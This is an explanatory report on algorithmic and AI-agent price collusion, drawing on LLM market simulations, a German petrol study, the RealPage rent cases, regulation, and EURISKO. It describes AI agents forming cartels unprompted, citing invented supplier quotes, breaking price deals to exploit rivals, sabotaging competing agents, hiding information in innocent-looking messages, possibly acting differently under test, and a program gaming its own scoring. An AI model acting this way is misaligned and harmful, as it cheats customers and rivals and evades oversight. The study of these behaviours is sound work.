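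Two firms that sell the same two products can collude by each giving up one of them. Suppose the price of each product is 24 minus the number of units the two firms make of it. Firm A can make the first product for 12 per unit and the second for 14, while firm B's costs are the reverse. If both firms compete in both products, each price is about 16.70 and each firm makes a total profit of about 29. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, each price rises to 18 and each firm's profit rises to 36.

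Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, describes a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues in which GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents moved towards dividing the market without communicating. Each withdrew from the product that its rival could make more cheaply. Some specialisation of this kind is efficient because it lowers production costs, but complete withdrawal also removes the competition that kept prices down.

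*Institutional AI* (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. According to Lee, pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Telling the agents not to collude did not reduce collusion, but an outside enforcement system did.

### Agents that can send messages

The agents in these experiments could communicate only through prices or output. When researchers let agents send messages, many of them made explicit agreements.

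In *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, language models trade in a simulated auction with an optional chat channel. Sellers submit asks, the lowest prices they will accept. If the highest bid is 63, competing sellers would normally ask for less than 63 to secure a sale. In one message, an agent proposed that the sellers "set all asks at 63 next cycle" and that nobody undercut. Models from every major developer used the channel to form cartels without being told to.

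The company Andon Labs runs longer simulations, in which an agent manages a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates, sets prices and deals with customers. Its score is its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email, pay and trade with one another.

In February 2026, Inc. reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had organised a price cartel in the Arena, where it competed against Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Opus 4.6 also tried to get a discount from a supplier by citing lower quotes it had invented. According to Futurism, when Opus 4.6 ran a machine alone, its final balance averaged just over $8,000, compared with just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro.

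Later models have not steadily improved or worsened. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models, and also performed worse as a business. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the later Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start price collusion in the Arena, and that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

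In a July contest between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, Sol persuaded the other agents to charge at least $2.15 for a bottle, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted in Reece (2026). Each agent paid $1.50 per bottle. The agents used human pseudonyms, and TechFeed reports that they knew their rivals were AIs but not which models.

Suppose 300 customers buy from whichever machine is cheapest. If all three agents charge $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and makes $65. If Sol charges $2.14 while the others stay at $2.15, it sells all 300 and makes $192. Sol is strategically exploiting its rivals as well as its customers, because the extra profit comes from persuading the other agents to keep their prices up.

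Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. One contest isn't enough to tell how much of these balances came from the broken agreement. News coverage such as Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) also reports a balance of $11,182 for Opus 5, but that was its average when it ran a machine alone.

The Harvard Gazette (2026) describes a study with Andon Labs in which 20 models ran vending businesses, some alone and some in groups of four that could communicate. It quotes Eugene Soltes as saying that the agents reproduced the short-sighted and biased behaviour associated with people.

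AI developers have also found collusion in their own tests. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost each tried to maximise their own profit. One agent warned in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and when the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

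When the company removed every direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny using a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but it doesn't report how high the prices were. Competing sellers with the same product and costs also end up at the same price, so identical prices are evidence of collusion only if they are well above cost.

Anthropic thinks collusion is easy for its agents partly because copies of one model behave similarly. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for a new branch of code. But similarity can also undermine cooperation. In a repeated game where each agent could cooperate or betray the others, all of them chose the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different histories and will not all be Claude.

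### When the sellers differ

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how much collusion depends on sellers being alike. They used the same demand formula as Fish and colleagues and an open 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and ran ten markets for each arrangement. Two agents told to consider only current profit charged the competitive price, while two patient agents, told to use a discount factor of 0.95, charged 1.80, which is 22% higher.

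When one agent was patient and the other was not, the average price was 10% above the competitive level. When both were patient but only one could see its rival's past prices, it was 7% above. When the language model was paired with a Q-learning program, it never settled into stable collusion, and prices were 2% to 8% above the competitive level. A difference in size between language models mattered much less. When a 14-billion-parameter model faced the larger one, the larger model led, the smaller one followed, and the price was 21% above.

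Differences in the instructions and the models may explain why the finding about patience seems to conflict with that of Fish and colleagues, whose agents ignored the instruction to prefer earlier profit. That instruction only said that earlier profit was better, while Keppo and colleagues gave their impatient agents a discount factor of zero. An owner who wants to prevent collusion may need to give a much stronger instruction than that earlier profit is better.

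Keppo and colleagues conclude that adding sellers eventually breaks up collusion, but their measure exaggerates this. They compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. In this market, the competitive price falls as sellers join, and the demand formula gives the correct comparison:

| Sellers | Price reached | Rise above 1.47, as reported | Competitive price for that number | Rise above that price |
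|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

Three agents reached exactly the price that a monopolist with three products would charge. Four agents took more than twice as long as three to settle on a price. Five agents never settled, so the figure for them is the lowest price in the final period. More sellers make collusion less stable, but even with five, customers paid well above the competitive price.

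Lee studied differences between developers, using the cheapest models from four companies with their reasoning set to the minimum. Each market had four sellers, with a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. Lee ran 20 markets of 200 periods for each combination of models, including these:

| Models used by the four sellers | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
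| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| Four GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 |

The GPT-5 nano sellers charged more than a monopolist would have, and lost so many customers that they earned less than they would have under competition. Their prices drifted for all 200 periods. A regulator who looked only at their profits might mistakenly conclude that competition was strong.

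Four of the 20 all-Gemini markets failed in a similar way. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00, and in these four markets the price stayed there, so each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

Mixed markets as a group were not significantly less collusive than markets with a single model. Mixed markets that included Gemini tended to have higher profits than would be expected from the single-model markets of the same sellers, while the market with one seller of each model had almost no profit gain. But none of the effects of mixing is statistically significant once Lee corrects for testing seven combinations. There is much stronger evidence that collusion varies between models than that mixing them prevents it.

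In mixed markets, Gemini sellers tended to settle at the highest prices, while DeepSeek and Claude sellers charged a little less and earned more. A firm whose agent keeps prices high may therefore increase its rivals' profits.

### Does anyone punish a cheat?

As with Q-learning, high prices in these experiments could come from threats of retaliation or from poor pricing. To distinguish the two, Tran and Yu refined the forced price cut. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one period, and compared its rival's next price in the two markets. As far as the software allows, both markets use the same random choices.

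Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the forced cut takes one of them to 1.63. A rival that matches the cut will charge 1.63 in the next period, while one that maximizes only current profit will lower its price by about 30% to 40% as much. Tran and Yu count a response as punishment only if it is stronger than this and the cut is unprofitable.

Of nine ready-made language-model pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 passed. It matched price cuts almost exactly, but reached cartel-like prices in only 2 of Tran and Yu's 8 markets. Its average profit was 14% above the competitive level, which was not a significant difference. Fish and colleagues ran a larger GPT-5.2 experiment, with 21 markets of 300 periods each, and found an average profit 22% above the competitive level. Tran and Yu's markets were shorter, and prices in two of them were still falling at the end. The two results are compatible, and both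 suggest that GPT-5.2 colludes in some markets but not in others.

Most of the other models seemed to rely on rules of thumb. When Tran and Yu multiplied all the money amounts by ten, most of the agents' prices moved closer to or further from the competitive level, even though this changed only the currency unit.

They also used reinforcement learning to train small language models against different rivals. In the main experiments, the model had 0.6 billion parameters:

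| Rival in training | What the model learned | What happened when two copies met |
|---|---|---|
| Its own copies | To charge its cost plus about 0.5 | Prices were near the competitive level, and neither copy responded to a price cut |
| A seller that copied its last price | Not to undercut | Prices were slightly above the monopoly level, but neither copy responded to a price cut |
| A seller that often undercut it | To copy its rival's last price | Most pairs kept prices high, and in 4 of 9 training runs they punished a 10% cut enough to make it unprofitable |

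The second kind of pair and the successful pairs of the third kind earned almost the same profits, about 50% above the competitive level. Someone who looked only at prices and profits could not tell that a cheat would gain in one market and lose in the other. Even the copies that punished cheating did so too weakly to make a price cut of 5% or less unprofitable. None of the language models learned on its own to start the costly price war that would have stopped the undercutting rival, mainly because they rarely tried one.

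In a separate trading simulation, Tran and Yu let agents send one message per period. Most messages proposed acting together, but none threatened punishment, and no agent retaliated when another was forced to trade aggressively.

As Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, concluded from tests of nine models, reading an agent's written reasoning may not reveal collusion.

Keppo and colleagues argue that a high price harms customers whatever process produced it. That is true while the price lasts, but how long it lasts depends partly on whether sellers punish rivals for undercutting them. In Lee's four-seller market, a seller that drops its price to 1.50 while its rivals stay at 2.05 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. After period 30, Gemini and Claude sellers lowered their own prices in response to only about a fifth of new undercuts. A new competitor could take many of their customers,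 but it would gain much less by undercutting agents that match every cut.

### From small simulations to real markets

Nearly all these markets have between two and eight sellers. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that a few agents negotiating prices can't show how a large society of agents would behave. This is a good reason not to predict the behaviour of a whole economy from these experiments, but it matters less for small markets, such as a town with three petrol stations.

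Twenty runs of the same experiment can give a fairly precise result for one model with one prompt, but they can't show how a different model or prompt would behave. All 220 Gemini sellers in Lee's experiments opened at 3.00, for example, so more runs would have revealed little about how other models choose an opening price.

Some of the prompts also push agents towards collusion. Andon Labs told its vending agents to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance, and the auction experiment told its agents to focus solely on profit. These experiments are still relevant to careless owners, since "make as much money as you can" is a natural thing to tell a business agent. A more careful owner would add a ban on collusion, but the evidence on whether bans work is mixed. A ban failed in *Institutional AI*, while Keppo and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini responded to an explicit instruction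 to avoid collusion.

Another difficulty is that language models, unlike the trading programs in Goldstein's simulations, can sometimes recognise a test. Their training text may include papers about these experiments. A model that detects a possible test might avoid collusion because someone may be watching, or collude freely because no real customers would pay. The experiments could therefore understate or overstate how much the same model would collude in a shop.

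Models also change faster than researchers can study them. GPT-4, which produced the best-known result, is obsolete. Collusive behaviour in Claude models fell with Opus 4.8 and returned with Fable 5. Lee's results come from cheap models with minimal reasoning, so they are weak evidence about the most capable systems, though a small shop might well choose a cheap model. Anyone deciding whether to trust an agent would need to test the current version with the instructions it will receive.

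An agent with access to a computer has many more ways to harm a competitor than one in a pricing game, which can do little except set a price. Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same software to rewrite, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Every model the company tested began to sabotage its competitors, for example by disabling their accounts or repeatedly shutting down their programs. Copies of Claude Mythos 5 ended 98% of these conflicts in a truce, but most conflicts between copies of the older Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

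## Prices and court cases from markets that use pricing software

### German petrol stations

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a government office as it happens. Phone apps use the data to help drivers find cheap petrol, but pricing software can also use it to track every rival's prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses these records to study what happened after AI pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017.

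Nobody published a list of the stations that bought the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how stations set prices. They tracked the number of price changes a day, the speed of response to rivals, and how strongly prices reacted to crude oil costs and local weather (Clark and Ershov, 2023). They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these measures came within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

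Stations that bought the software may also have been better run, so comparing their profits with those of other stations could mislead. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since head offices sometimes help stations pay for new technology. Using this method, they estimated that adoption raised a station's margin (the difference between its price and the wholesale price) by about 15%.

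In an earlier draft of their paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found no significant change in margins at stations that were alone in their postcode, although software that only forecasts demand better should help those stations too. In markets with two stations, margins stayed the same if only one adopted the software and rose by about 38% if both did. Prices in those markets went up by 4 cents a litre, or €2 for a 50-litre tank. The published version extends the result to markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted.

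Margins began to rise only about a year after every station in a market had adopted pricing software. Stations also became more likely to cut their prices immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

This resembles what Calvano and colleagues saw in their simulations, but the German programs can't have learned in the same way. A station that changed its price ten times a day would make about 3,650 changes a year, while the simulated programs typically needed 850,000 periods to learn. If the German programs learned to keep prices high, they learned much faster, perhaps because vendors first train them on past prices and sales. Managers might also have caused the delay by overruling the software or adjusting its settings during the first year, although vendors say that most customers let it run without intervention.

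The main result has survived several revisions since an early draft by Assad, but the estimates have changed:

| Version | Stations counted as adopters | Average rise in margin | Rise where every station adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 draft | – | 9% | 28% |
| 2021 draft | 30% | 9% | 38% |
| Final version | 20% | 15% | almost 40% |

The fall from 30% to 20% shows how hard it is to identify adopters from prices alone. Random mistakes about who adopted could change the size of the effect, but they wouldn't explain why margins rose only where every station adopted. Margins may instead have risen because head offices told stations to charge more when they introduced the software, but then margins should also have risen at stations without competitors.

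### A shared vendor or separate programs

Software can raise prices when a single vendor advises many rivals, or when each rival's own program learns separately to keep prices high. People often confuse the two in public debate about "algorithmic collusion".

In Brown and MacKay's example of two firms with no costs, each firm charges 1.00 under competition and 2.00 in a cartel. A vendor that advises both firms can recommend 2.00 to each, so neither program has to learn how to punish a rival. But a firm that rejected the advice and charged 1.33 would raise its profit from 1.00 to 1.33 if the other stayed at 2.00, so the vendor needs a way to keep its customers from overruling it. Programs without a common adviser would have to find the high price by trial and error and then give each other an incentive to keep charging it.

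A court can order a vendor to change software that several firms share. If separate programs have learned to keep prices high, there may be no shared software to change and no message to use as evidence.

The German study can't fully distinguish separate learning from the effects of a shared vendor. Harrington (2024) notes that software from one vendor, a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany, and Assad and colleagues could not observe which product each station used. The one-year delay fits separate learning somewhat better, since a vendor that wanted to coordinate prices could have done so immediately. But copies of one program that learned from pooled data might also take a year. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software, which would show how many competing stations share a vendor.

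### Online sellers

Pricing software at first lowered prices on Amazon's marketplace. Musolff (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, found that merchants who started using repricing tools cut their prices by about 17%, and that market prices fell by about 10%. The tools may not have caused the whole drop, because a merchant may buy one just when her rivals have begun to undercut her.

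The companies that sell these tools then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a merchant's price in the hope that competitors will follow. Suppose two sellers undercut each other by a cent at a time, from $20 down to a minimum of $15. With plain undercutting, the price falls to $15 and stays there. If one seller's program jumps back to $20 whenever it reaches the minimum, the other's program follows to $19.99 and the undercutting starts again. Customers then pay about $17.50 on average.

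In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, resetting eventually raised both competitors' prices and market prices by 11.4%. A 10% fall followed by an 11.4% rise would return prices almost exactly to their starting level, although the two estimates come from different sets of products. Price cycles were still rare in Musolff's data, even among products with at least one merchant using a repricing tool. Musolff's model predicts that cycles could become much more common, with an average price at the monopoly level.

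Resetting fits the definition of strategic exploitation, since it is profitable only if rivals' programs follow the increase. But the vendors designed the strategy and merchants chose to use it, while the programs only followed instructions.

Brown and MacKay found signs of a different effect in hourly prices for allergy medicines at the five largest online retailers in that category. Two of the retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two weekly, early on Sunday mornings. The fastest retailers reacted quickly to price changes by the slower ones. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers about 30% more.

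This fits their theory that a slower firm charges more because it expects a faster rival to undercut any price it sets. But with only five retailers, the effect of speed is hard to separate from other differences between them, such as delivery or customer loyalty. The estimate that differences in speed raised prices by 5% comes from a simulation based on these data, not from observing prices before and after a retailer got faster software. In the theory, the programs don't have to learn, because each follows a rule its owner chose.

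### Apartment rents

The best evidence on what happens when one vendor advises many competitors comes from the US apartment rental market. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) uses archived industry surveys, press releases and companies' social media profiles to identify which apartment managers adopted pricing software between 2005 and 2019, and combines this with annual rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas. By the end of 2019, about a quarter of the buildings in the data used such software, and all twenty of the largest managers had adopted it. The two main products were YieldStar, owned by RealPage, and LRO, which RealPage bought in December 2017.

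Pricing software helped some tenants. During the recession of 2008–2010, landlords who used it charged lower rents and filled more apartments than landlords of similar buildings who didn't. In the recovery of 2014–2016, they charged more and left more apartments empty. Both results suggest that the software responded to market conditions faster than managers did on their own.

Calder-Wang and Kim looked for coordination by comparing neighbourhoods where different shares of buildings used the same pricing software. Adopters charged higher rents and had lower occupancy where more of their neighbours used the same product. Neighbours that used the other product made no significant difference. If the software only made rents more responsive, rents and occupancy should rise or fall together as more buildings adopt it. The results point to coordination among customers of one vendor, but rising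 costs in those neighbourhoods could produce the same pattern.

The researchers therefore estimated how readily renters in ten cities switch between buildings, and compared two assumptions about landlords. For an apartment that rents for $1,500, the estimates might imply a markup of $300 and a cost of $1,200 if each landlord maximises its own profit, or a markup of $325 and a cost of $1,175 if landlords with the same software maximise their joint profit. Outsiders can't see a landlord's true cost, but it should not change because a neighbour adopts the same software. The better assumption is the one whose implied costs are unrelated to neighbours' software choices and other factors that affect only the markup.

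This test favoured joint profit maximisation among users of the same product, but found no significant evidence of coordination between the products before the merger. It also found no significant evidence of coordination among the merged firm's customers as a group, perhaps because RealPage did not integrate the two products straight away. Coordination raised rents by an estimated average of $25 a month per apartment. For the 4.2 million apartments priced using the software, this comes to about $1.3 billion a year, though the paper gives $1.5 billion.

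The test shows only which of the two assumptions fits better, and a third might fit better than either. A landlord who learns from pooled data that demand is strong may raise the rent without caring about anyone else's profits. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) try to separate this effect from collusion.

The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also tried to isolate the effect of coordination. It estimated $70 a month per apartment, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis*. These figures imply about 4.5 million apartments, so most of the disagreement is about the effect on each apartment. The estimates range from $25 to $70 because they depend heavily on the assumptions, even when economists agree that coordination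 raised rents.

Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the algorithms and do not claim to know how the coordination arose. Their results would look the same whether RealPage's software learned to coordinate rents or its designers wrote rules that had that effect. Lawsuits have provided more information about this.

### What the law treats as an agreement

The Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp explains that all three require an agreement between at least two independent parties. Explicit collusion therefore breaks the law, but tacit collusion usually doesn't. Banning tacit collusion directly would be hard, because a court can't sensibly order a shopkeeper to ignore a competitor's prices.

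In a "hub-and-spoke" cartel, each seller (a spoke) makes an agreement with the same organiser (the hub), and the sellers need not speak to one another. Hovenkamp applies this idea to vendors of pricing software. If a vendor collects sales data from competitors and sends back a summary, courts usually treat this as an information exchange, which is often lawful. If each customer also commits to charging the price the vendor recommends, the arrangement becomes price fixing.

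In the RealPage case, a judge described landlords as agreeing to set prices using a pool of competitors' private data, and reasonably believing that their competitors did the same. Hovenkamp considers this price-fixing. But in *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court found no unlawful agreement among hotels that used similar software. The hotels did not have to accept its recommendations, though they usually did, and an "autopilot" feature could upload the prices automatically.

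Hovenkamp thinks the court in *Gibson* was wrong. The hotel software's promotional materials described recommendations based on demand and guests' willingness to pay, and did not mention a pool of rivals' private data. That may explain part of the difference between the two cases. But his practical point is good, because a hotel that accepts nearly every recommendation has given the vendor much of the real authority over its prices, even if its contract leaves the final decision to the hotel.

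### RealPage and its customers

After ProPublica published an investigation in 2022, dozens of tenants sued RealPage. The US government also sued in August 2024 and added six large landlords to the case in January 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the landlords gave RealPage confidential data on applications, new leases, renewals and occupancy, and RealPage used these data to recommend rents to their competitors. The department also alleged that competing landlords discussed pricing strategies at meetings RealPage hosted.

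Some of the alleged harm came from simple rules called "guardrails," which overrode the software's model and, prosecutors said, tended to push rents up. Suppose a rule lets a rent rise by up to 5% a week but fall by no more than 2%. If the model recommends raising a $2,000 rent by 5% one week and cutting it by 5% the next, the rent rises to $2,100 but falls only to $2,058. The person who writes such a rule has already chosen this strategy, so the program doesn't have to discover it.

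RealPage agreed to a settlement in November 2025. The proposed terms generally ban its software from using competitors' private data to recommend a rent. RealPage may still train its models on such data if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. Its existing models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state. Limits on rent changes must be the same for increases and decreases, and each landlord must set its own. RealPage may not make it harder for a landlord to reject a recommendation, and a monitor will check its compliance for three years.

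The ban on private data removes the most direct way to coordinate rents, and the right to reject a recommendation lets landlords undercut one another. But competing landlords can still buy the same software, trained on the same old data, and feed it the same public rents. If separate copies of a program can learn from public prices alone to keep prices high, these terms would not prevent it.

Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press that RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing. A lawyer for the company told ProPublica that RealPage's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. Calder-Wang and Kim's results support this for the recession but not for the recovery. Prosecutors cited a landlord that told RealPage it had begun raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months.

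Tenants did receive money from a separate lawsuit. A federal court approved nearly $360 million in settlements for rents paid between October 2018 and November 2025 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Spread over 4.2 million apartments, that is about $86 each before legal costs. If the software added $25 a month for those seven years, the overcharge was about $2,100 per apartment, and the settlements recover roughly 4% of it. The share may be this low because of weaknesses in the tenants' case as well as the cost of proving it. According to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the defendants deny wrongdoing and the court did not decide who was right.

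In July 2026 the Justice Department announced a proposed settlement with Willow Bridge, the fourth of the six landlords to settle. Prosecutors alleged that Willow Bridge and other landlords shared data through RealPage and also talked to one another about rents, strategies and the software's settings. Under the proposed terms, the company may not exchange sensitive information with competitors or use an algorithm that draws on their private data. It must accept a monitor if it uses another company's pricing algorithm that has not been certified under the settlement's process. Hovenkamp stresses that the terms go beyond price fixing because they restrict the exchange of information itself.

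### No case yet about learning alone

In 2016, the UK's CMA found that two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used pricing software to carry out the agreement. The case was legally easy because people, not the software, made the agreement. British authorities also opened an inquiry into hotel chains in March 2026, but an inquiry is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

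None of these cases rests only on programs that learned to keep prices high. RealPage and Willow Bridge faced claims about shared data, meetings and rules that people had written. The evidence that programs can learn to collude by themselves comes mainly from simulations. The German study is the closest researchers have come to showing it in a real market.

Lawyers also disagree with AI researchers about what would happen if AI agents made an agreement without their owners' knowledge, as the vending-machine agents did in Andon Labs' tests. Hovenkamp holds that algorithmic collusion requires human participation, and that liability depends on what the people agreed to do. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (Riemer et al., 2026) argues that authorities could readily prosecute firms whose chatbots arranged higher prices by email, because the emails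 would be direct evidence of a conspiracy. Even with the emails, a court would still have to decide whether an agent can form an agreement on its owner's behalf when the owner asked only for higher profit.

Even the emails might be hard to find. The CMA cites experiments in which AI agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in an innocent-looking message about the weather.

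### New rules for pricing software

A 2025 California law, AB 325, narrows the gap for shared software by amending the state's antitrust act to cover anyone who distributes "a common pricing algorithm" and coerces others into adopting its recommended prices. Riemer and colleagues write that a recent California law also helps plaintiffs who lack direct evidence of a conspiracy. A case under the new law concerns software that uses data from competing petrol stations to recommend prices and can send those prices straight to the pumps.

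Hovenkamp thinks the new law would have changed the result in *Gibson*, but that isn't obvious from the clause he quotes. The hotels were free to reject the software's advice, so a court would have to find that the vendor coerced them in some other way. The clause also applies only to a common algorithm, so it probably wouldn't cover two petrol stations whose separate programs learned to match each other's price cuts.

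According to March 2026 guidance from the CMA, Britain's competition regulator, competitors can break the law by exchanging sensitive information through a software provider, even if they never communicate directly. The provider can be liable too. The CMA advises firms to find out what data a pricing tool uses and, for tools built on language models, to test different prompts and include an explicit ban on collusion. It offers rewards of up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels and has begun to screen markets for algorithmic collusion.

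The CMA can also open a market investigation and remedy coordination, tacit or explicit, without first proving an agreement. This may be the most useful power for dealing with separate programs that learn to keep prices high. If UK petrol prices followed the German pattern, the CMA could in principle act without proving that any station owners had made an agreement.

*Opinion 26-A-05* (2026), from France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May 2026. Agents that complete purchases for shoppers were not yet available in France when the authority published the opinion. The 84% figure covers agents of every kind, so it doesn't show how many competing shops would share a pricing agent. But if sellers hand pricing to general-purpose agents, many rivals will probably rely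 on the same few suppliers, and it will become harder to distinguish rivals that share a vendor from rivals that use separate programs.

These measures might not help if prices rose without coordination, as in Brown and MacKay's theory. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that antitrust law can't solve that problem and proposes rules on when and how firms may set prices. For example, a regulator could let all retailers change prices only once a day, at the same hour. This would remove the advantage of faster software but also delay price cuts when costs fall.

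### Certifying agents before they set prices

Riemer and colleagues would go much further and require AI agents that reason in writing to pass a test before making market decisions. They put agents built on the DeepSeek-R1 model in a simulated market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. The agents tended towards tacit collusion, even when told not to collude. The researchers could also steer the agents towards extreme collusion or strong competition, and another language model could not tell the difference from the agents' written reasoning.

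They conclude that neither an owner's instructions to an agent nor the agent's reasoning can show whether it will compete. A regulator should therefore assume that such agents will collude, and require firms to prove otherwise by showing how the agents behave in realistic simulations. They argue that the law tolerates tacit collusion between people mostly because it is difficult and unstable, so that justification disappears if AI makes it easy.

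Critics say that simulated markets are too simple to predict what happens in real ones. Riemer and colleagues reply that simple markets probably understate collusion, because real ones have stable competitors and predictable seasons, which help sellers coordinate. This reply is too confident, because real markets also have features that make collusion harder. Collusion weakened in Calvano and colleagues' simulations when sellers came and went, and in Keppo and colleagues' experiments when one agent was less patient than the other.

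A certificate would also be hard to design, because an agent's prices depend on its instructions and rivals as well as its model. A regulator would need to test the model with its instructions against several kinds of rivals, and repeat the test after every important change.

Choosing what to measure is also difficult. Clark and Ershov suggest testing pricing algorithms in advance and flagging any that respond to a rival's price cut in order to keep prices high. But competitive sellers also cut prices when a rival does. A rule that discouraged every quick response would protect whichever seller cut first, and might leave the other sellers' customers paying more. Tran and Yu's test, which ignores ordinary competitive responses, would avoid this. The regulator would also have to measure prices, since some programs can keep them high without punishing rivals.

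### Acting now or waiting for better evidence

Those who would rather wait before regulating can point out that pricing software lowered rents during a recession and, at first, lowered prices on Amazon. The best evidence of learned collusion comes from a single country, where every petrol station can see its rivals' prices. Existing law was enough to change how RealPage handles its customers' data. A certification scheme introduced now might test models that are obsolete by the time they pass, and its cost would be hardest on small merchants and new software companies. That could leave the market to a few large vendors, so that more competitors would use the same software.

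One argument for acting is that enforcement after the fact is weak. Programs that learn to keep prices high may leave no messages or agreements for an investigator to find. Customers lose money in the meantime, and the tenants' settlements suggest they will get little of it back. In 2018 Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government on competition, suggested that if evidence of harm emerged, the law could make firms prove that their algorithms had not contributed to an infringement, or extend liability to the outside experts who supply the algorithms. The German petrol study is evidence of such harm, though from only one market.

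Waiting could also make the evidence worse, because economists measure the software's effect by comparing sellers who use it with sellers who don't. Assad and colleagues needed stations that had not adopted it, and Calder-Wang and Kim needed landlords who had not. Once every seller in a market uses pricing software, economists lose that comparison. Regulators could preserve some of it cheaply by requiring large sellers to record which pricing software they use, when they started, and how often their staff overrule it. These records would show whether competing sellers share a vendor, and researchers would not have to guess who had adopted the software. The requirement would not limit anyone's prices.

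## Case reports of programs that traded or ran a business

A case report follows one program closely enough for readers to examine who had real authority, whether the program exploited anyone, and whether people could step in. Price records from thousands of petrol stations can reveal an average effect, but they can't show who made any particular decision.

### A fleet its designer would not have built

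In 1981 EURISKO, a program by the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat, won a national tournament of the war game Traveller. Contestants design a fleet on an imaginary budget of a trillion credits, under hundreds of pages of rules, and then fight each other. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that Lenat had never played the game. He gave the program descriptions of 146 concepts, such as acceleration and beam lasers, and it improved its fleet over about 10,000 simulated battles.

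Most contestants built about twenty agile, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Budgets were equal, so each EURISKO ship cost about a fifth as much as an opponent's. In the first battle EURISKO lost 50 ships, about half its budget, while its opponent lost 19 out of 20. The fleet also included a tiny unarmed ship that ordinary enemies could hardly ever hit. That idea came from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat survived round after round.

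Lenat read the results each morning, encouraged the promising ideas and removed mistakes. He credited himself with 60% of the win and the program with 40%. The program had produced all the unusual designs, but he could reject any of them. A person may also have found the main weakness in the rules, though the evidence is thin. *Hobby Pages* (2025), a hobbyist's look back at the contest, reports that the 1981 runner-up had a similar fleet of many small, heavily armoured ships.

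EURISKO exploited gaps in the rules and didn't need to mislead its opponents. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and published the final version only about a week before the tournament. EURISKO won again, because some of its rules of thumb still worked in the new game. The organisers then said they would end the tournaments if Lenat entered and won in 1983, so he stayed away.

The program also learned to cheat its own scoring system, which gave each concept and rule of thumb a numerical worth and recorded what had created it. One new rule of thumb looked for the most valuable concepts and listed itself as their creator. Its worth kept rising until Lenat noticed that it did nothing useful. This is closer to strategic exploitation than anything in the tournament, because the rule raised its score only by corrupting the scoring.

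### The flash crash and Knight Capital

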